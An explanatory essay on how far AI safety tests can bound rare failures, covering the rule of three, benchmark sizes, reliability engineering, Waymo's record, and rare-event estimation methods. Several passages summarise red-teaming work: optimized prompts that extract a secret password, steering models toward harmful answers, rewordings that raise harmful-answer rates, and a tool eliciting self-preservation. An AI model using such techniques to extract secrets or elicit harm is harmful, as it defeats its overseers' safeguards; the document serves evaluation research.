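A test can cover every kind of request and still be too small to catch a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. Evaluators often report that a model gave no harmful answers. How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts, how similar they were to each other, and whether they resembled real use.

### The rule of three

Write *p* for the chance that a model fails on one trial and *n* for the number of trials. The model passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. By convention, evaluators rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of:

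(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper bound. An evaluator who used it on many models would set the bound too low for at most 5 percent of them. The chance that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what was known about the model beforehand.

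If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3 percent. For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, that would mean between zero and 30,000 failures daily.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Daily failures at that rate, with 10 million requests |
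|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |

An evaluator who is worried about one category can count only the questions in that category. The company's 1,000-question test has 500 questions on coding but only 50 on medical advice. If a model gave no dangerous answers to those 50, as many as 5.8 percent of its medical answers could still be dangerous.

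A single failure in *n* trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A developer who fixes the fault and tests again needs new questions, because the model has now been adjusted to pass the old ones.

### Similar prompts and repeated answers

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent, but people often write test prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses a request for instructions to make a poison, it will probably also refuse 24 rewordings of that request, so they add little information.

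Suppose the prompts come in families of *m*, and write ρ (rho) for the correlation between results within a family. It is 0 if two prompts from one family are no more alike in their results than any other two, and 1 if they always give the same result. Write *v* for the variance of a single result, a measure of how much it varies by chance. The variance of a family's total is then:

*m* × *v* + *m* × (*m* − 1) × ρ × *v* = *m* × *v* × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

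If the prompts were independent, it would be only *m* × *v*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A set of 1,000 prompts then gives about as much information as 294 independent ones, so after a test with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, instead of 0.3 percent. If the correlation were 1, the set would give only as much information as 40 independent prompts, one for each family.

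Bandana Kaur, who uses this example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cautions that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only an approximation. A more exact method models the correlation directly, but by either method, a clean result is weaker evidence when the prompts are similar. A run without failures can't show whether failures occur together, so the evaluator has to get the correlation from somewhere else, such as an older model that failed on some of the prompts.

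Asking for several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. For four prompts, the model gave a response that Anthropic's scoring rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Users receive individual responses, however, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were bad, so the five responses to a prompt were clearly not independent.

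Repeated sampling is still useful for estimating how often one prompt leads to a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared three responses per prompt with deeper sampling on the same set of about 90 prompts. Models with similar scores at three responses could have substantially different failure rates when sampled more. Broadwater treats the responses as independent but warns that this may make the estimates look more certain than they are.

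### What existing safety tests can rule out

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test sets for AI safety, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 100 requests has a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. At one failure in 1,000 the chance is 59.4 percent, and at one in 10,000 it is 94.9 percent.

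Kaur says the sets are several orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic harms. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would require the largest set to be about 140 times its present size and the smallest about 1,200 times. A clean result on AdvBench still rules out failure rates above 0.57 percent, and Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

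Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose an old model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a new one fails on 0.5 percent. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With the eight test sets, that chance would be between 15 and 59 percent.

Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from a single failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests passes all of AdvBench 59 percent of the time, and a model that fails half as often passes it 77 percent of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. For a test of this size, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the failure rates being compared are below about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker evidence above that. Kaur still finds safety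 benchmarks informative about common failures.

The audit has limits, most of which Kaur states. It assumes the failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each test set, so it measures what a test of that size could show, not how any model behaves. The sets also measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The main calculations treat every prompt as independent, which makes the sets look better than they are.

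### From the test to deployment

Even a very large test places no limit on failures in deployment unless there is some reason to expect its results to carry over. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice only when a message is full of typing errors, and every prompt in the test is neatly written. The model would pass a million such prompts but could still fail on most medical requests in deployment if most users type carelessly.

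Kaur makes the argument in general terms. Suppose all the failures belong to one group of requests. That group can be arbitrarily rare in the test and still make up nearly all of the requests in deployment. A test with no failures then puts an upper bound on the failure rate for the test's own mix of prompts, but not for the deployment mix. To bound the failure rate in deployment, an evaluator needs an assumption that links the two mixes.

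If no type of request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate can be at most ten times the test's. Finding no failures on 1,000 independent prompts drawn from the test's mix then gives an upper limit of 3 percent for deployment, compared with 0.3 percent for the test's mix. This assumption fails if deployment includes types of requests missing from the test. If those requests make up 8 percent of traffic, they could add up to 8 percentage points to the failure rate.

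The link is much simpler if the test is a random sample of real requests. If more than 0.3 percent of requests caused failures, a random sample of 1,000 would probably include at least one of them, even if the evaluator had never thought of that type of request. This is one reason to replay large samples of real traffic before a release. The results apply to future traffic only if it resembles the sample.

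The evidence suggests that existing safety tests are only weakly linked to real use. Kaur found that the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, is far from that of ordinary chats. A second method, based on meaning instead of shared words, gave nearly the same result, and the two sets were about as far from each other as from the chats. Passing both is therefore not good evidence that a model would do well on real traffic.

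The sets might still closely resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### The older argument from safety engineering

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

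Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion from a different direction. They consider an observer who starts with no information about a system and then sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is:

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

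If a system has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failure is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify a 50% chance of another thousand, and justifying the same chance for a billion more hours would take a billion failure-free hours. Someone who expects a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test must have largely believed it before the test began.

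In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to cover 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

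*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an email in which Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but limits it to cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers update their models often, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old record still counts.

A chatbot can have a similar problem because so many people use it. If it handles 10 million requests a day, it must fail on fewer than 1 in 3.65 billion to average less than one failure a year. Showing this would take about 11 billion independent trials with no failures.

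### Ways around the limit

These arguments concern very rare failures, whereas a few million miles without a failure are enough to set a useful limit on the rate of common ones. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's rate was no higher. The same hundred cars could drive that far in two months. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

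Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. With fewer inputs, each one can carry a higher risk of failure without exceeding the overall limit. If a test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. An AI system that advises on a few decisions a year might qualify, but a busy chatbot would not.

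Faster computers have made large tests more practical. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. They add that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides if an answer is correct. For language models, another model often makes that decision. If it notices only 60 percent of failures, finding no failures in 1,000 prompts still leaves a possible failure rate of up to 0.5 percent, instead of 0.3 percent. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also flag about 300 in a test of 299,572 prompts, and somebody would have to check them all.

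Targeted searches can find some rare failures with far fewer trials. Another option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

The company with the public assistant could do something similar by adding a filter that blocks dangerous medical answers. Suppose it wants no more than 1 in 100,000 medical answers to be dangerous when they reach a user. If the model produces one in 1,000 and the filter misses one in 100 of those, the company meets its target. It could test the model with 2,995 medical prompts and the filter with 299 dangerous answers, a total of about 3,300 trials instead of nearly 300,000. (Each test gives 95 percent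 confidence separately, so confidence in both together is somewhat lower.)

The calculation works only if the filter is as good at catching this model's mistakes as it was at catching the test answers. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with systems that combine versions of the same program written by separate teams. The versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two of them together are less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. A filter built from a similar language model may well miss the first model's errors.

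The company can also narrow what the assistant is allowed to do. If the assistant refuses to recommend doses, the company has to show that it almost always refuses, which is easier to check automatically than whether its doses are almost always right. But users lose a service that some of them may want.

Evidence about how engineers built a system can supplement testing. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to products that already work well, and keeping safety functions separate from everything else. They doubt that such evidence can establish extreme reliability. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula puts the chance of another success at only 11/12 when nothing else is known about the method. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the real one. This kind of evidence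 is probably even weaker for language models, because their behavior comes mostly from training rather than from a design that an engineer can read line by line.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the degree of confidence required. When the evidence falls short, they see a choice between deploying with limited confidence, accepting a less strict requirement at first, and not deploying. Kalra and Paddock favor pilot studies and rules that change as experience accumulates.

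### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, now has an operating record that nobody had when Kalra and Paddock did their calculations. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 percent less common.

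The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. It is strong evidence about injury crashes, which are common enough to count. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Waymo had to estimate how many human crashes were not reported to the police.

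An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar pattern across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles overall and human drivers had 4.06. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own, more recent figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and count a different kind of crash.

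On November 11, 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, including one near Burlingame that three cars drove into, and that another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles blocking the road. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction, and the state noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier corrective action. Nobody was hurt, and the cars didn't hit anything.

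Waymo's good safety record is compatible with the freeway problem. Its human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, so the comparison cannot show that its cars are safer than people on freeways. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anything. The miles driven therefore put a limit on the likely crash rate on surface streets, but not on the rate of the freeway failure that worried the state.

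California responded by limiting Waymo to surface streets, where its record is strong. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

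To judge whether the problem is fixed, the state would do better to count the closures the cars encounter than the miles they drive. Even millions of miles on open freeway would not rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 per closure, but 299 varied freeway closures would, if the cars entered none of them.

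## Searching for edge cases and estimating how often they occur

A test on 299 freeway closures measures how often a driverless car mishandles a closure. To work out how often that happens per mile, evaluators also need to know how often the cars encounter closures. Similarly, an evaluator who looks for a chatbot's failures will find them much faster than one who samples ordinary requests, but the failure rate in that search is not the rate users will experience.

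*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rare event exploration, which studies what unusual behavior looks like, from rare event estimation, which measures its statistics, including how often it occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations give little evidence of how often a behavior occurs.

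### Tests that look for failures

A behavioral checklist makes testers consider situations they would otherwise skip. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows the idea from software engineering. Its CheckList is a grid of language abilities and types of test, with a tool that generates many test sentences for each cell. One cell might check whether a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative handles the word "not" correctly. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial product also used CheckList to find new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

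The overall failure rate depends on how many sentences the tester chooses to put in each cell. If a template produces 500 sentences with double negatives and the model fails on 300, the 60 percent failure rate applies only to double negatives, which users may rarely write.

Stress tests deliberately collect difficult cases. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that resemble challenging examples from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Such a set is useful for comparing models. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production. But when a set consists of an old model's failures, the comparison tends to favor the new model, because a new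 model that failed just as often overall, but on different requests, would score better on it.

Anthropic built a tool called Bloom that generates scenarios to test for one behavior, such as self-preservation, and used it to compare 16 models. Bloom's elicitation rate is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behavior. Because Bloom writes the scenarios to bring the behavior out, a model with a rate of 30 percent might show it far less often in ordinary conversations.

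In red-teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a model fail, often by improving on attempts that nearly worked. The success rate depends heavily on the searcher's skill and patience. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice and can miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails in real use, even when the search finds nothing.

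### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the results of a targeted search to estimate how often failures occur in real use. The evaluator tests the cases they suspect will cause failures more often than those cases normally arise, then weights each result to correct for this.

Suppose the red team at the company with the public assistant finds that the assistant sometimes gives dangerous answers to messages that mention two medicines. Such messages make up 1 percent of requests, and the assistant fails on 1 percent of them. For now, assume it never fails on anything else. The true failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

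If the company tests 10,000 ordinary requests, it will see one failure on average, with a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Its estimate of the failure rate will have a relative error (the typical random error as a share of the true rate) of about 100 percent. The company could instead take half of its test requests from messages that mention two medicines.

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Share of test | Trials | Expected failures | Weight |
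|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions two medicines | 1% | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 5,000 | 0 | 1.98 |

Each failure's weight is its category's share of real use divided by that category's share of the test. Messages about two medicines are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure among them counts as 0.02 of a failure. With 50 failures in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. But a count of 50 failures typically varies by about 7, so the relative error is now about 14 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 trials to be as precise.

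For the general formula, write *P*(*x*) for the probability of request *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) for its probability in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on the request and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* requests drawn from the test mix:

Estimated failure rate = (1 / *n*) × Σ *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

A request appears in each trial with probability *Q*(*x*) and then contributes *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*). Multiplying the two cancels *Q*(*x*) and leaves *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*), which is the request's contribution to the true failure rate. So the estimate is right on average for any test mix, as long as *Q*(*x*) is above zero for every request that could cause a failure.

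The weights are accurate only if the shares used to calculate them are accurate. If 2 percent of real messages mention two medicines, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and the 14 percent error does not include this mistake. The company also has to search about 500,000 logged requests to find 5,000 such messages. That is usually much cheaper than running the assistant on all of them and checking the answers.

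Now suppose the assistant also has a fault that nobody suspects: it gives a dangerous answer whenever a message contains a blood test result in an unusual unit. This happens in 1 request in 10,000, never in a message about two medicines, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. There is a 60 percent chance that the 5,000 trials on other requests include no such message. The company would then still estimate 1 in 10,000, with the same error of only 14 percent. If the trials included one such message, its weight of 1.98 would raise the estimate to about 3 in 10,000.

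By the rule of three, 5,000 trials with no failures rule out only failure rates above 6 in 10,000. Unsuspected failures could therefore add as much as that to the total, six times the company's estimate. The company should report this limit next to the estimate.

Spending all 10,000 trials on messages about two medicines would produce about 100 failures and cut the relative error to 10 percent, but those trials could never reveal the blood test fault. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that a good test mix has to cover every region where failures occur, and that designing one generally requires the information the method is supposed to provide. They add that importance sampling produces many failures by design, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

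### Letting a program find the trouble spots

Evaluators can sometimes use a program to learn from failures which inputs cause trouble. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems, each with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each.

The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures came when the water's part of the ratio was 1. The model would treat the 1 as one cup and convert it to teaspoons, which the problem did not ask for. In a problem about colored golf balls, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

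Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find values that tend to appear in failures. The program first makes every value equally likely and runs the model on a sample of problems. It then makes the values that appeared in failures more common in the next sample and repeats this for ten rounds. Finally, it mixes the resulting distribution with the original one so that every version of the problem remains possible, and uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

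The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. The model answered each problem 16 times, and the most common answer counted. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Taking the most common answer removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are the ones the program can learn to find. Most of the savings Kim and colleagues report are more than twofold, but they caution that the method may work less well when a model answers only once, as a chatbot normally does.

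The method can distinguish between models that look equally good. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but their failure rates were 0.0254, 0.0328 and 0.0614 percent, so the least reliable failed 2.4 times as often as the most reliable. The models were fairly small and the problems were invented, with every value equally common, so these rates don't show how often the models would get customers' arithmetic wrong.

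For some failures, no search will find an example. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, a method for such cases. Activation extrapolation runs a model on ordinary inputs, records some of its internal values, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often values drawn from that distribution would fall in the region that produces the bad output. In ARC's experiments, the rare event was one particular next word after a random string of text, with a true probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

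Importance sampling gave the best estimates. ARC still considers extrapolation promising because it doesn't need to find an input that causes a failure. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The experiments only tested models of one to four layers and a single word of output, whereas a harmful plan might take many steps.

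### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that have not appeared in testing. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behavior. A model might refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, yet have a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with some and a one-in-10,000 chance of complying with others. The forecast uses these differences, which a count of refusals would not show.

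The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and ranks them. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 should be as risky as the worst one, and about 1 in 100 as risky as the tenth worst. The next step converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores. If 1 query in *n* has a score of at least ψ, the line is:

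ln(1 / *n*) = *a* × ψ + *b*

The evaluator finds *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores, then extends it to a larger *n*:

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast. Suppose the line puts the 1-in-100 query at a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the 1-in-1,000 query at 10<sup>−4</sup>. On this line, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1 percent, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10 percent for the worst of 100,000. The forecast can therefore show a serious risk even when the test produced no failures.

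To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from a small sample and compared them with the results from a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

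These results come from a simplified version of the problem. For most forecasts, the unwanted behavior was producing one specific sentence of instructions, because a developer can calculate that sentence's probability without sampling answers. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled answers and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In every experiment, the "deployment" queries came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real users and attackers change what they ask.

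Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The prediction fails if the pattern changes below the deepest measurement. Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the forecast in such cases and found several sources of error.

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high for nearly any practical combination of sample sizes, which is safer than making it too low. If the true pattern is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. A rare type of query that is missing from the test but present in deployment is dangerous because the forecast is then likely to be too low.

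They tested that case in two experiments. In one, a model was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts tried ordinary tricks, but a few contained text that a program had optimized to extract the password. In an example with a simplified set of prompts, the line predicted a 35 percent chance that the worst prompt would succeed, and the true figure was 93 percent. The other experiment used a small navigation game in which 0.15 percent of the layouts were full of traps. Test sets contained an average of 0.15 such layouts, and deployment sets about three.

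Schwarzer and Niekum chose these proportions to make the forecast fail, so the experiments don't show how often it would fail in practice. Their analysis of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, suggests that it could also fail on real data. They looked at the highest values of four measures, including response length and toxicity, and the patterns differed so much between measures and between sample sizes that no single correction would fix them all.

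One proposal is to train a model so that its failures follow a predictable pattern. The first version of this training often made models more predictable by increasing the risk on many queries, so a revised version blocked changes that increased risk. In the password game, the revised training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the worst leaks, but the main experiment used a very small language model.

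The company's blood test fault shows why a missing type of request matters. Nine times out of ten, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would include no message that triggers the fault. The company could then fit the line perfectly and still have no warning of a type of request on which its assistant always fails.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Forecasting starts from the chance that each query gets a bad answer, which can be too small to measure from a few sampled answers. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without special wording to get around the models' refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent had received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9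 percent.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values, a technique called steering. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They could compute both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next.

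The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original. With too much steering, most harmful answers would be ones the original would almost never give, and the estimate would depend on a few answers with very large weights. Angell and colleagues used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose how much to steer and when in an answer to switch back to the original model. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

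The estimated chance of a harmful answer also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in a million. For the worst rewording, it was 19 percent. The lower figure is uncertain because they checked it with 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a probability that small, but the difference is still very large. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when the next user phrases the request differently.

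They then predicted the worst risk among unseen queries from the estimates for a sample of queries. If a share *s* of queries has a risk no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds that limit is 1 − *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers split the reworded requests at random, so almost every "unseen" query had close variants in the sample.

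Steering requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which outside evaluators often don't have. The estimates also depend on the model that judges whether an answer is harmful. Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to build and tune the unsafe version, and such examples are hard to get if the failure is extremely rare.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for such examples by training a copy of the model to make the event more likely. They replace a yes-or-no test for the event with a measure that rises gradually as the event becomes more likely, and train the copy to increase it. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in their simplest category, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient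 as ordinary sampling, even including the training. These events depended on whether particular tokens appeared in the text, so the estimates could be checked independently. The models were small, and judging harm in a long conversation is much harder than checking for tokens.

Yang and colleagues warn about what they call under-coverage, where a retrained model learns one easy way to produce the event and neglects others that are more likely in the original model. The evaluator would see many failures and still get a bad estimate, just as the company could find 50 failures involving two medicines and know nothing about the blood tests.

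*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the original model unchanged. The method generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies the likelier ones and drops some of the others. For example, if 1 of 100 unfinished answers seems likely to end in the event, the method might make 10 copies of it and divide its weight of 0.01 among them, so that each has a weight of 0.001. The event's estimated probability is the total weight of the finished answers that show it.

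Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers. Poor grouping makes it less precise, so a single run could still miss the event. They use the model's internal values to judge which answers are promising, so again only people with access to those values can use the method.

### Increasingly severe responses across many prompts

Eshra and colleagues need only a model's responses, so they could test commercial models. They vary the prompts and measure how severe each response is, for example by its length. Their method builds on subset simulation, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. *SCARCE* (2026) describes subset simulation as long established in structural engineering.

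In one experiment, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. A program then made small changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the new response was also at least that long. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the steps gives the estimate:

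0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The estimate was about 1 prompt in 3,000. The experiment took 3,700 runs, and that many random prompts would have produced only about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.31 percent.

These rates apply to very unusual prompts, each a string of 40 tokens picked randomly from the vocabulary of a small language model. In the Claude experiment, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the original random prompts, which suggests how little they resemble normal requests. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the rate of overlong responses fell from 54.5 to 0.93 percent.

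Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The comparison applies only to the chosen prompts, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 would produce more overlong responses for real users. The method's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in the four cases the researchers compared, but the researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

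### What each method assumes

| Method | What it estimates | What the evaluator needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Failure rate for the sampled requests | Enough trials to see failures | Future requests resemble the sample |
| Importance sampling of requests | Failure rate in real use | The real share of each suspected group | The test includes enough of every kind of failing request |
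| Forecasting from the worst cases | Highest risk among many more queries | A failure probability for each test query | The pattern continues, and the test contains every important failure type |
| Steering or retraining | Chance of a bad answer to one prompt | Model weights and a reliable judge | The altered model covers the original's main ways of failing |
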